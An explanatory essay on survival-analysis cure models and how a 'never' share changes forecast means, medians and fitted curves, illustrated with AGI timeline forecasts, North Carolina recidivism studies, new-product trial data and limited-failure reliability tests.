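# Forecasting when something will happen if it may never happen

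## What does a forecast look like when the event may never happen?

A forecast of timing spreads probability over the dates on which an event might happen. Engineers forecast when a part will fail, doctors when a patient will relapse, and some researchers when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, will arrive. Most of these forecasters assume the event will happen and estimate only when. That assumption is safe for death, but not for a relapse, which many patients never have, or for AGI, which may never be built. When an event may never happen, a forecaster needs to estimate both how likely it is to happen at all and when it would happen if it did.

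The tools for keeping those answers apart come from survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event, used mostly in medicine and engineering. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional survival models assume everyone under study will eventually have the event. Cure models, which date from the 1940s, drop that assumption for patients whom a treatment may have cured. Nearly all of their notation also works for a forecast of AGI, but the central number, the cured share, changes meaning. In a trial with 500 patients, a cured share of 20% means about 100 people, even if no doctor can tell which ones. AGI is a single event, so a 20% chance that it never happens is a degree of belief about one outcome.

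### The event date and its curves

Let T be the event date, the time from the day of the forecast until the event happens. If the event never happens, T = ∞. Infinity here is a bookkeeping device, which gives every possible history a value of T, including the histories in which nothing ever happens. Statisticians do the same: *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (2026), for instance, defines the event time on a scale that runs from zero up to and including infinity. The probability that a forecast puts on that last point is its never share, π:

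π = P(T = ∞)

The cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), gives the probability that the event has happened by time t. In an ordinary forecast it climbs towards one, but with a never share of π it climbs only towards 1 − π. *Defective Subpopulations* (Trindade, 2021) illustrates this with a batch of manufactured parts, in which "mortals" will eventually fail and "immortals" never will. If 25% of the parts are mortal and 40% of the mortals have failed by a given date, then 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%, of the whole batch has failed. However long the test runs, no more than 25% of the batch can fail.

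Statisticians call a distribution like this, whose probabilities over finite dates add up to less than one, defective or improper. Nothing is wrong with it, despite the names. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, call the distinction "merely terminological" because when the scale includes the point at infinity, the missing probability is assigned to that point and the total is one.

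It is often easier to work with the opposite of the cumulative curve. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death. For AGI, "survival" means only that the world is still waiting.) To see its shape, take the two-step recipe that Vila and colleagues give for T. First toss a weighted coin that comes up "never" with probability π. If it does, T is infinite. If it does not, draw a date from the arrival distribution, the distribution of T on the assumption that the event does happen at some time. The world is still waiting at time t if the coin came up "never", or if it came up the other way and the drawn date lies beyond t. Adding the two probabilities gives

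S(t) = π + (1 − π)·S_u(t)

where S_u is the survival function of the arrival distribution. S_u falls to zero in the long run, so S falls to π. This is the mixture cure model, which the literature usually traces to a 1952 paper by Berkson and Gage. Readers who go on to that literature should check the letters first, since Vila and colleagues write p for the share that never has the event and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues write p for the share that can.

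The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of the event at t, roughly the chance per year that it happens at that time. A hazard of 0.03 per year means that, if the event has not happened yet, the chance of it in the coming year is about 3%. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (Alvares, Lázaro and colleagues, 2020) sets out how the hazard determines the survival function. If Λ(t) is the hazard summed from zero to t, then S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)). In ordinary models this sum grows without limit, so S falls to zero. With a never share of π, S cannot fall below π, so the hazard summed over all future time is only ln(1/π), or about 1.61 when π is 20%. Giving some probability to never therefore implies a hazard that dies away in the long run.

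The horizon, H, is the last date up to which anyone observes or scores whether the event has happened. If the event happens by H, the record shows its date. If not, the record shows only that T, the event's date, is greater than H, and statisticians call the case censored. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) states that every case that will never have the event ends up censored, while a case that can have it may or may not be. A censored record therefore doesn't show whether the event will happen after H or never.

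### Two forecasters who agree until 2100

Take a forecaster, A, who at the start of 2026 gives AGI a 20% chance of never arriving. The other 80% A spreads over an exponential arrival distribution with a mean of 25 years. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, in this case 1/25 or 4% a year, so that if AGI is coming at all, A thinks it equally likely to turn up in any year that begins without it. A's survival function is

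S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8·exp(−t/25)

Under A, the probability that the event has not yet happened is 0.494 after 25 years, at the start of 2051, and 0.2415 after 74 years, at the start of 2100. Of that 24.15%, 20 points are the probability that it never happens, and the other 4.15 points are the probability that it happens in 2100 or later. The hazard of A's arrival distribution is constant, but A's overall hazard falls from 3.2% a year at the start to 2.4% after 25 years and about 0.7% in 2100.

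Forecaster B draws the same curve up to 2100 but is certain that AGI will come. B's never share is therefore zero, and B spreads the remaining 24.15% evenly from 2100 to 3100.

Two forecasters give the same probability to AGI by every date this century, so they would make the same bets if those bets paid out by 2100. But one thinks there is a one-in-five chance that humanity never builds AGI, while the other is certain that humanity eventually will.

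### What happens to means, medians and other summaries

People usually publish a forecast as a mean, a median or a range rather than a whole curve. Any probability that the event never happens affects each of these summaries differently.

If there is any positive probability that the event never happens, even one in a million, the mean waiting time is infinite. The survival curve shows why, because the mean equals the area under it. A's curve never drops below 0.2, so each further year adds at least a fifth of a year to the area, which is therefore infinite. B's mean is finite, at about 154 years (2180), but it deserves little trust because some 121 of those years come from the area after 2100. If B had spread the 24.15% it puts after 2100 over ten thousand years, the mean would have been about 1,240 years, with no change to B's forecast for this century. A forecaster who wants an average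 can report the mean wait given that the event happens (25 years for A), along with the probability that it never happens. Another option is the average wait up to a fixed date, which counts any longer wait as ending on that date. Up to 2100, that average is 33.8 years for both A and B.

Medians and other quantiles work better. The median is the date when the cumulative curve reaches one half, which for A is 2050, after 24.5 years. If AGI does arrive, A's median is 2043, after only 17.3 years. In general, the whole forecast reaches probability q on the date when the arrival distribution reaches q/(1 − π). For A's median, that is 0.5/0.8, so the median of the whole forecast is the 62.5% point of the arrival distribution.

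| Summary | A, given arrival | A, whole forecast | B, whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% point | 7.2 years (2033) | 9.4 years (2035) | 9.4 years (2035) |
| Median | 17.3 years (2043) | 24.5 years (2050) | 24.5 years (2050) |
| 75% point | 34.7 years (2060) | 69.3 years (2095) | 69.3 years (2095) |
| 90% point | 57.6 years (2083) | none | 660 years (2685) |
| Mean | 25 years (2051) | infinite | 154 years (2180) |

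The gap between A's two columns grows from two years at the 25% point to seven at the median and 35 at the 75% point. A's curve never reaches 80%, so the second column has no date by which AGI is 90% likely. If a survey form requires one, A has to invent it.

A forecast has no finite median once the never share reaches one half. With A's arrival distribution, the median is 2070 if the never share is 40% and 2124 if it is 49%. At 50%, the cumulative probability of arrival approaches one half but never reaches it, and above 50% it levels off below one half. "No finite median" is then the correct answer to when AGI is more likely than not to have arrived, but it does not mean that the forecaster thinks AGI is far off. Someone with A's arrival distribution and a never share of 55% still gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2046.

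The common error is to quote the median given arrival as if it were the plain median. It is easy to make because surveys often ask first whether the event will happen and then when, and the second answer fits in a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a recent case. The institute asked its expert panel how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The report's text states the condition, but the heading above it gives 2050 as the median forecast without it. Together, the two answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. The panel's 75% point given arrival was 2065, which implies a 60% chance by that year. The plain median therefore lies between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line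 between the two points puts it around 2057. That figure is rough, since the median probability and the median year may come from different people, but dropping the condition always makes the event look nearer than the forecaster believes it to be.

Medians given arrival can also make comparisons between forecasters misleading. A's is 2043, while B, who is sure of arrival, has a median of 2050. A reader who saw only these medians would conclude that A expects AGI seven years sooner, even though their forecasts are identical until 2100. Conditioning on arrival before 2100, as the institute did, avoids this error, because both forecasters then give a median of 16.1 years, in early 2042. That is still eight years earlier than the plain median they share.

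Fitting a curve that has no place for the never share is a second way to lose it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Atkinson describes combining published AGI forecasts by first fitting a gamma distribution to each. This is a flexible bell-like or falling curve over positive times, and its cumulative probability always rises to one. For a forecaster with A's beliefs, the fit would replace the 20% on never with a long tail of late dates. Atkinson's combined curve reaches 90% in 2104, but it doesn't show how many of the contributors thought the probability would ever reach 90%.

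### Three things people mean by "never"

A never share is only as clear as the word, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

Some people who say "never" mean that the event is impossible in principle. Nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, for example, however much they spend. In a cure model, this corresponds to literal immunity, which statisticians seldom insist on. As Mudunkotuwa and colleagues remark, nobody is immune to death, so when death is the event under study, the "cured" are better understood as patients whose hazard has become negligible after long enough observation.

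Others mean that the event is possible but that something prevents it, or that people give up on it for good. In survival analysis, an event that happens first and prevents the one of interest is called a competing risk. Alvares and colleagues analyze the records of 1,000 patients whose white blood cell counts had collapsed after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors were watching for bloodstream infections while the counts were low. A patient who recovered or died before getting an infection could no longer get one during that period, so the probability of ever having such an infection was below one even though no patient was immune. For AGI, the competing event might be a catastrophe or a lasting ban. Abandonment counts only if nobody ever resumes the work, since a fifty-year pause makes T later but still finite.

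Some published forecasts deliberately set this second sense aside. The forecasting group AI Futures, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but the resulting curve leaves out bans, slowdowns and loss of interest. It can't be compared with A's curve until someone estimates the probabilities of those too.

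In its third and loosest sense, "never" means that the event does not happen by the last date anyone asked about. Medicine similarly counts a cancer patient as cured if they live five years after diagnosis, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn against confusing this convention with the statistical condition for estimating a cured share. Some cure models use a similar convention in their mathematics. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) works with a distribution that moves all the probability beyond the last observable event time to infinity. With 2100 as that last time, the convention would give both forecasters a never share of 24.15%, which is 4.15 percentage points too high for A and entirely wrong for B.

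π covers only the first two senses. The third is S(H), the probability that the event has not happened by the horizon H. S(H) is at least as large as π because it also includes cases where the event happens after H. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100, which is an S(H). That 20% may reflect a belief that AGI will never exist, a belief that it will come in 2150, or some of each, and the answers don't show which.

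## How can a distribution leave room for never?

Most standard distributions for waiting times, such as the exponential, put all their probability on finite dates. Survival analysis offers three main ways to leave some for never. The first adds a group that can never have the event. The second assumes that the event needs a hidden cause and that the number of such causes may be zero. The third gives an ordinary distribution parameter values at which its probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of never. All three can produce a 20% probability of never, but for different reasons, and with the third a forecaster can arrive at that number without choosing it.

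### Adding a group that never has the event

The mixture cure model gives some probability to "never" and spreads the rest over possible dates. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to a 1949 paper by Boag, who had collected data on cancer patients from several centers in England. Among patients who died of the disease, survival times were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. Boag reasoned that if most patients in a sample had started treatment early, a follow-up ten years later would find a similar pattern of deaths and a large group still alive and free of symptoms. Boag therefore assumed that treatment permanently cured some proportion of patients, and that the rest would die of cancer at lognormally distributed times unless something else killed them first.

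Boag fitted this model to 121 women with breast cancer and found a substantial cured share. Maller and colleagues reanalysed the same records and estimated the share from the level at which the survival curve flattens. They got 30%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%. The curve is nearly flat after 90 months, apart from one death at about 120 months. An exponential distribution for the uncured patients fitted these data slightly better than the lognormal, but Boag kept the lognormal because it also suited the other cancers in the collection.

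Berkson and Gage, who usually get the credit for the model, published their paper three years after Boag's. Berkson and Gage treated the cured share as one unknown constant and gave everyone else a standard survival curve, as Bremhorst and Lambert (2013) explain in *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines*. The idea later spread beyond medicine. According to *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis*, some economists call it a split population model and reliability engineers call it a limited-failure population model.

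To fit a mixture, statisticians look for the never share and arrival distribution that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the data they observed. Alvares and colleagues set out what each patient contributes. A patient who has the event at time t contributes the density f(t), and a patient who still has not had it when observation stops at time c contributes S(c). In a mixture these become

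event at t: (1 − π)·f_u(t)

no event by c: π + (1 − π)·S_u(c)

where f_u is the density of the arrival distribution. The first term has a factor of 1 − π because only a patient who can have the event could have had it at t. The second is the mixture's survival function from the previous section.

Suppose treatment cures 30% of patients and the others live three years on average, with exponentially distributed survival times. Under this mixture, a death at two years contributes 0.7 × 0.171, or 0.120, to the likelihood. A model with the same three-year average but no cured share would give 0.171, so each such death counts somewhat against the mixture. A patient who is alive after ten years contributes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.036, or 0.325, about nine times the 0.036 from the model without a cured share. A patient who is alive but has been followed for only one year contributes 0.80 under the mixture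 and 0.72 without it, and so hardly affects the comparison. Evidence for a cured share comes mainly from patients who have gone a long time without the event.

A forecast of AGI has no such sample. It has only a single unit that has not yet had the event, which contributes one term of the second kind to the likelihood. That term is largest when π equals one, so maximizing the likelihood would lead to the absurd conclusion that AGI will certainly never come. The forecaster has to get π from somewhere else, such as the record of comparable cases or their own judgment.

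### Counting hidden causes

In the mixture model, the cured share is just a number. The promotion-time model explains where that number comes from. Yakovlev and Tsodikov developed it in 1996, and Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha extended it in 1999. As Bremhorst and Lambert describe the biology, each patient has some number N of cancerous cells, and each cell takes a random time to grow into a detectable tumor. The patient relapses when the first tumor appears, so a patient with no such cells is cured.

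The model assumes that N follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for a count of rare, independent occurrences, with mean θ. The probability of exactly n cells is then exp(−θ)·θⁿ/n!. Let F(t) be the probability that a given cell has produced a tumor by time t. A patient with n cells has not relapsed by t only if none of them has done so, which has probability (1 − F(t))ⁿ. Weighting this by the probability of each n and adding up gives

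S(t) = exp(−θ)·Σ [θ(1 − F(t))]ⁿ/n! = exp(−θF(t))

because the sum is the standard series for exp(θ(1 − F(t))). In the long run F(t) rises to one and S(t) falls to exp(−θ), which is the probability of having no cells at all. An average of 1.61 cells per patient gives a never share of 20%.

F describes how long a single cause takes, and the event happens as soon as the fastest cause is complete, so F is not the arrival distribution. If θ is 1.61 and each cause takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 25 years, the median wait for the event is 14.1 years. Forecaster A has the same never share but uses that exponential distribution as the arrival distribution, which gives a median of 24.5 years.

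The model is useful for showing how an intervention could change the never share. In a paper by Pal and Roy, reviewed in Sanyal's *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), treatment destroys some of the initial causes. If patients start with an average of four cells and treatment leaves each one active with probability 0.4, the average falls to 1.6 and 20% of patients are cured. A treatment that leaves each cell active with probability 0.1 would cure 67%.

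These figures depend on the Poisson assumption as well as the average. Sanyal also describes a version by Teh and colleagues in which N can follow a negative binomial distribution, which is more spread out, so more patients have no cells and more have a great many. Its never share is (1 + φθ)^(−1/φ), where φ measures the extra spread. With the same average of 1.61 cells and φ = 1, the never share is 38% instead of 20%. A forecaster applying this model to AGI might treat the causes as research approaches that would each eventually succeed. An estimate of the average number of such approaches would not determine the probability that there are none. The forecaster would also have to assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they all rely on the same chips and funding.

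### Letting an ordinary distribution fall short of one

The third construction has neither a cured group nor a count of causes. The Gompertz distribution has a hazard of b·exp(at), where b is the hazard at the start. In ordinary use a is positive and the hazard grows exponentially, as human death rates do over much of adult life. If a is negative, the hazard shrinks exponentially, and over all future time it adds up to only b/(−a). The survival function then levels off at

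π = exp(b/a)

If b = 0.05 and a = −0.03 a year, the hazard starts at 5% a year and halves about every 23 years. Over all time it adds up to 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67, so the probability that the event never happens is exp(−0.05/0.03), or about 18.9%.

*The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (Peres, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) attributes this version of the Gompertz to Cantor and Shuster (1992). The paper's formula for the survival function is also a promotion-time formula, with θ = b/(−a) and an exponential F, so the worked example above could equally describe an average of 1.67 hidden causes that each take 33 years on average. Peres and colleagues point out that the hazard can only fall. A forecaster who thinks AGI will become more likely each year for a decade or two, and less likely after that, cannot use this distribution.

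The inverse Gaussian distribution does allow such a rise and fall. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) describes it as the distribution of the time at which Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, first reaches a given level. For example, a walk might start at a distance x from a barrier and drift away from it by an average of μ a year, while random movements with a standard deviation of σ over a year push it back and forth. The event happens if the walk ever touches the barrier.

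The probability of ever touching it, q(x), follows from a short argument. To cover a distance of x + y, the walk must first cover x and then, starting afresh, cover y. This means that q(x + y) = q(x)·q(y), which holds for an exponential, q(x) = exp(−kx). To find k, note that the probability must stay the same on average over a very short step. The drift lowers it in proportion to μk, while the random movement raises it in proportion to σ²k²/2, because an exponential curve bends upwards and gains more from a step towards the barrier than it loses from an equal step away. The two effects cancel when k = 2μ/σ², so

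P(the walk ever reaches the barrier) = exp(−2μx/σ²)

and the never share is one minus this. A walk that starts 10 units away, drifts away by 0.1 a year and has a yearly standard deviation of 3 reaches the barrier with probability 80.1%, which leaves a never share of 19.9%. Doubling the drift raises the never share to 35.9%. Sanyal gives the same result for a starting distance of one, as 1 − exp(2a/b), where a is the drift towards the barrier (negative here) and b is σ². The hazard begins at zero, since the walk needs time to get anywhere, and then rises before fading as walks that have not yet hit the barrier drift out of range.

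### Why the total hazard decides

One rule covers all three constructions. Because S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ is the summed hazard, letting t go to infinity gives

π = exp(−Λ(∞))

The never share is positive exactly when the hazard, summed over all future time, is finite. In the promotion-time model, the hazard is θ times the density of F, so the total is θ because a density sums to one. In the defective Gompertz model, the total is b/(−a).

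A hazard can fall towards zero without leaving a never share. Suppose the hazard is 1/(20 + t), which starts at 5% a year and falls to about 1% after 74 years. Its sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically, so the survival function, 20/(20 + t), falls towards zero. After a thousand years, there is still about a 2% chance that the event hasn't happened. With no drift, the random walk is also certain to reach the barrier eventually, although the average wait is infinite.

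A mixture can have a finite total hazard even if its arrival distribution has a constant hazard that adds up to infinity. Dividing the density of the mixture by its survival function gives

h(t) = (1 − π)·f_u(t)/S(t) = h_u(t) × (1 − π)·S_u(t)/S(t)

where h_u is the hazard of the arrival distribution. The last fraction is the probability that the event will still happen, given that it has not happened yet. Bremhorst and Lambert derive the same relation for the promotion-time model. For forecaster A, h_u is 4% a year throughout, while the fraction falls from 80% at the start to 60% after 25 years and 17% after 74. Multiplying the two gives A's falling hazard from the previous section. A does not expect AGI to become harder to build, but each year without it makes A less confident that it is coming at all.

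Another forecaster, C, might hold that AGI remains possible throughout but that funding and interest will gradually dry up. Suppose C puts the hazard at

h(t) = 0.04/(1 + 0.25·exp(t/25))

This is A's hazard written as a single formula, so C has the same survival function as A, which levels off at 20%. Any curve with a positive never share π can also be turned into a mixture by setting S_u(t) = (S(t) − π)/(1 − π). As a mixture, the defective Gompertz above describes an event with an 18.9% chance of never happening and a median wait of 12.5 years if it does happen.

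Forecasters A and B make the same predictions until 2100 and different ones afterward, but A and C make the same predictions for all dates, so neither the date AGI arrives nor its failure to arrive could favor one over the other. A and C can still disagree about what would change the outcome. If A's 20% is the probability that AGI is impossible in principle, new funding in 2060 would leave that 20% unchanged, whereas C would expect the funding to make AGI more likely to arrive. To settle that disagreement, they would need evidence about what drives the hazard.

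### Stating the never share or implying it

A forecaster using a mixture states the probability of never directly, while one using a fading hazard states today's rate and how quickly it fades, which together imply that probability. Mixtures remain the most common choice in Sanyal's review, where only two of the 26 papers use defective distributions, but several recent papers argue for the defective approach.

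*Regression Modeling for Cure Factors on Uterine Cancer Data* (Silva Neto, Louzada Neto and Tomazella, 2025) argues that a mixture model is harder to estimate because it needs an extra parameter to represent the cured share. A Gompertz model can avoid this by letting the parameter *a* take either sign. A negative estimate of *a* implies a cured share, while a positive one gives the ordinary Gompertz, in which everyone eventually has the event. *A New Approach for Bayesian Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Cure-Survival Outcomes* (Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues, 2025) adds that the fitting procedure for traditional cure models can fail when the survival curve flattens at a high level, or when a patient's characteristics imply a cure probability close to zero. The paper applies its model to a trial of epilepsy drugs, where the Gompertz curve for the time until treatment failure was defective,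 meaning it implied that treatment would never fail for some patients.

The numerical benefits matter to someone fitting a model to hundreds of patients, but they don't help with a forecast of a single event. Whether a defective distribution saves a parameter also depends on which mixture it is compared with. A defective Gompertz has two parameters, one fewer than a mixture built on a Gompertz but the same number as forecaster A's mixture, whose parameters are the 20% and the 25 years.

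The main objection to defective models is that, as Sanyal notes, the probability they give to "never" comes solely from the limiting tail of the chosen distribution. An assumption about the hazard centuries from now therefore fixes that probability, even if the forecaster hasn't thought about it. The table shows how much this assumption matters for four hazards that all start at 5% a year.

| Hazard | No event after 10 years | After 25 years | After 74 years | Never |
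|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05·exp(−0.02t) | 63.6% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.05·exp(−0.03t) | 64.9% | 41.5% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| 0.05·exp(−0.04t) | 66.2% | 45.4% | 30.6% | 28.7% |
| 1/(20 + t) | 66.7% | 44.4% | 21.3% | 0% |

After ten years the four curves are within about three percentage points of one another, but their never shares range from zero to 29%. The second and fourth rows stay within about three points of each other at all three dates, yet one has a never share of nearly a fifth and the other has none. A forecaster who chose the exponential fade for convenience would be assuming an 18.9% chance of never without any argument for it.

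Mixtures still have this problem when statisticians estimate π from data, because the estimate depends on the tail of the arrival distribution. In a forecast based on judgment, though, the forecaster at least states π explicitly, and others can ask for the reasons behind it.

The two approaches also differ in how a forecast responds to news. Suppose a forecaster with a fading hazard and a never share of 20% decides, after a technical breakthrough, that the chance of AGI in every future year is twice as high. Doubling the hazard doubles its total, which squares the never share and cuts it from 20% to 4%. Halving the hazard would raise it to 45%. The epilepsy model works the same way, since each patient's characteristics multiply a common hazard and so change the probability of cure. If the common curve is defective, every patient's curve is too, so no patient can have a cure probability of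 exactly zero, which might be wrong for some of them.

In A's mixture, doubling the hazard of the arrival distribution brings the median given arrival forward from 17.3 years to 8.7, but the never share stays at 20%. Whether the never share should change too depends on the news. Cheaper chips might bring AGI closer without showing that it is possible in principle. But a long-term commitment of funding should reduce the never share if that share is based on the fear that people will give up.

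A forecaster can keep the fading hazard and still state the never share directly. The uterine cancer paper rewrites its model with the cured share as a parameter, which makes it possible to study how surgery, age and the stage of the disease affect that share. The model is a generalized Gompertz, which has an additional parameter, ψ, that makes the curve more flexible. It has three parameters in total, the same number as the mixture built on an ordinary Gompertz. With ψ, the never share becomes 1 − (1 − exp(b/a))^ψ, so setting ψ to 2 in the earlier example would raise it from 18.9% to 34.2%.

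For the simple defective Gompertz, the same rewriting gives b = a·ln(π). A forecaster who wants a never share of 20% and a hazard that fades at a rate of 0.03 a year must start with a hazard of 4.8% a year. If that seems too high for the coming year, the forecaster has to change either the never share or the rate of fading.

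## What do groups with never-reoffenders, never-buyers and unfailing parts show?

Criminologists, marketing researchers and reliability engineers estimate what share of a group will never reoffend, buy or fail. To do this, they follow hundreds or thousands of people or parts and record which ones have the event and when. Some of these estimates have improved forecasts considerably, while others have made them worse.

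### People who never return to prison

Schmidt and Witte (1987), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, studied people who left North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. Maltz and McCleary had introduced split-population models, another name for mixture cure models, to criminology in 1977. Schmidt and Witte trace the statistics to a 1961 paper by Anscombe, although Boag's cancer model is older.

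The state released about 9,500 people that year. Roughly half of the records lacked some information, usually about alcohol or drug problems, and Schmidt and Witte discarded them. They randomly split the remaining 4,618 people into 1,540 for fitting their models and 3,078 for checking them. In April 1984 they searched the state's prison records to see who had come back, which gave them 70 to 81 months of follow-up. In the fitting sample, 36.6% had returned.

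The rate of return rose at first and then fell quickly. Schmidt and Witte fitted five curves to it, first assuming that everyone would eventually return and then allowing for a share who never would. Four are standard distributions for waiting times, and the fifth, the Laguerre, is an exponential multiplied by a polynomial for flexibility. The table gives each curve's largest error on the check sample, which is the widest gap at any time between the predicted and actual shares of people who had returned.

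| Curve | Largest error, no never share | Largest error, with never share | Predicted return within 25 years, no never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.9 points | 2.4 points | 94% |
| Weibull | 4.9 points | 1.7 points | 89% |
| Lognormal | 3.7 points | 0.5 points | 78% |
| Loglogistic | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 78% |
| Laguerre | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 52% |

Adding a never share, which takes one extra parameter, cut the lognormal's largest error from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5. Without it, every curve except the Laguerre predicted too many returns late in the follow-up, because returns must continue if everyone eventually goes back. With a never share, the people still out of prison are increasingly those who will never go back, so the predicted rate of return can fall as fast as it did in the data. The Laguerre's rate could already fall that fast, and adding a never share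 did not improve it on this measure. Schmidt and Witte (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models*, added people released in 1979–80 and again found that a never share greatly improved predictions of timing.

The last column shows the same five curves' predictions beyond the period covered by the data. All five were fitted to data on the same people over about six years, but their predictions for 25 years ranged from 52% to 94% solely because of the choice of curve.

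Under the lognormal with a never share, an estimated 45% would eventually return and 55% never would. By the end of the follow-up, 36.6% had returned, about four in five of the predicted returners. The other 8.4 points were a forecast that the check sample could not test. Its 3,078 people came from the same prisons and years as the 1,540 in the first sample, so their returns could show whether the curve had fitted the first sample by luck, but not whether returns would stop at 45%.

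For that, Schmidt and Witte used a few earlier studies with very long follow-ups, including a thirty-year one by McCord, and judged a long-run figure of about half to be reasonable. But the Laguerre model without a never share also predicts about half after 25 years. The North Carolina data are strong evidence that returns slow sharply after the first few years, but much weaker evidence that 55% of those people would never have gone back.

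Bierens and Carvalho (2007), in *Semi-Nonparametric Competing Risks Analysis of Recidivism*, make a similar criticism. They find split models appealing for released prisoners but argue that the models need very long follow-up, such as the 21 years in a study by Escarela and colleagues. They say that even 70 to 81 months left some difficulties with the fit. Their own data covered about 60 months, which they considered too short to include the share who never reoffend in their model.

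In the North Carolina data, "never" also meant only that someone never returned to that state's prisons. Schmidt and Witte could not remove people who had died, so someone who died before returning, or who went to prison in another state, counts as never having returned. They cite evidence that few people return to prison elsewhere but that released prisoners die at a considerably higher rate than the general population. Part of the 55% therefore reflects death, a competing risk, and is not evidence that prison reformed anyone.

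With so many people, Schmidt and Witte could also examine separately what affects whether someone returns and when. In their fullest lognormal model, race, sex and hard-drug use changed the probability of ever returning but had no statistically significant effect on the timing. Whether the original offense was a felony, or a crime against property, changed the timing but not the probability. Age, earlier imprisonment, alcohol problems and time served affected both. These results partly depended on the choice of curve. When an exponential replaced the lognormal, age, earlier imprisonment and alcohol problems no longer had a significant effect on timing.

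### What ten years of records add

Much longer follow-ups of other groups now exist. Alper, Durose and Markman (2018), in *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism*, followed 401,288 people released from state prisons in 2005 and found that 83% had at least one arrest within nine years. A later US Bureau of Justice Statistics report covers people released in 24 states in 2008. About 66% had an arrest within three years and 82% within ten, and 61% had returned to prison within ten years.

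The 61% who returned to prison within ten years is well above the 45% that Schmidt and Witte estimated would ever return, but it doesn't refute their estimate. It comes from many states, three decades later, and includes people sent back for breaking the terms of parole or probation. The comparison shows that an estimated never share is specific to a group and the rules it is under. It also depends on the event being counted. Over the same ten years, 18% of the same people were not arrested, and 39% did not return to prison.

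Of the people released in 2008, 34% had no arrest within three years, but nearly half of that group had one during the next seven. Stopping the study at three years and counting the whole 34% as "never" would have overstated the share who are never arrested again.

The published percentages allow a rough check of how well a fitted curve would have predicted the ten-year figure. Police arrested 43% in the first year and 66% within three. An exponential curve that passes through those two points and allows for people who are never arrested again levels off at 70%, 12 points below the actual ten-year figure of 82%. A lognormal curve through the same points, with no allowance for such people, reaches 86% after ten years, about four points too high. The exponential did worse mainly because its shape was wrong for the people who are eventually arrested. A lognormal that does allow for people who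 are never arrested again can pass through all three points, and it implies that they make up about 11% of the group. But that model has three parameters and was fitted to three points, so its good fit is no evidence for the 11%.

### Shoppers who never try a new product

Grocery manufacturers face the same problem when they test a new product. After a few months some households have tried it, and the manufacturer wants to know how many more will. Marketing researchers have modeled this since at least 1960, and some of their models cap the share of households that will ever try the product. The remaining households are the "never triers".

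Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998), in *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models*, compared eight published models on data for 19 new products. Each product had gone through a year-long market test that tracked purchases by a panel of households (1,300 households for one product). The data give the number of households that had tried the product by the end of each of 52 weeks. In a later review, *Forecasting Trial Sales of New Consumer Packaged Goods*, Fader and Hardie (2001) concluded that including a component for households that will never try the product often makes forecasts worse. In their view, a good forecast needs to allow for differences between households and for influences such as promotions.

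Differences between households can produce a curve that looks as if it has a ceiling when it has none. Suppose every household will try the product eventually, each with its own constant weekly hazard λ. The keen households try it early, which leaves the slow ones, so the hazard for the whole panel falls. If λ varies between households according to a gamma distribution with shape r and rate α, averaging exp(−λt) over all of them gives

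S(t) = (α/(α + t))^r

This falls to zero, so there are no never triers. With r = 1 and α = 20, it is the survival function of the slowly fading hazard 1/(20 + t) from the previous section.

Two forecasts are made halfway through a year-long product test. In the first, 20% of households will ever try the product, and those households have a hazard of 5% a week, so 9.6% of all households have tried it by week 13 and 14.5% by week 26. The second uses the gamma formula with r = 0.134 and α = 11.6, which gives the same two percentages. The forecasts are still fairly close at the end of the year, at 18.5% and 20.4%, but after three years they are 20% and 30%.

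This may be why including never triers in a model improves forecasts so little. Some households will never buy a given product, as when people without a dog see a new dog food. But half a year of sales data gives little information about how many such households there are, so including them can make the forecast worse. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the forecast can never rise above it. Released prisoners also differ from one another, so some of the slowdown in North Carolina could come from people who were slow to return rather than people who never would.

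### Parts that never fail

Engineers have a firmer basis for assuming that some parts will never fail, because they often know what makes a part fail. *Limited failure population life tests*, a 1987 paper by Meeker, deals with integrated circuits. A small proportion of them leave the factory with a defect that a simple inspection can't find but that will eventually make them fail. The others have virtually no chance of failing under carefully controlled conditions. Engineers can then use a laboratory test of limited length to estimate both the proportion of circuits that are defective and how long those circuits last.

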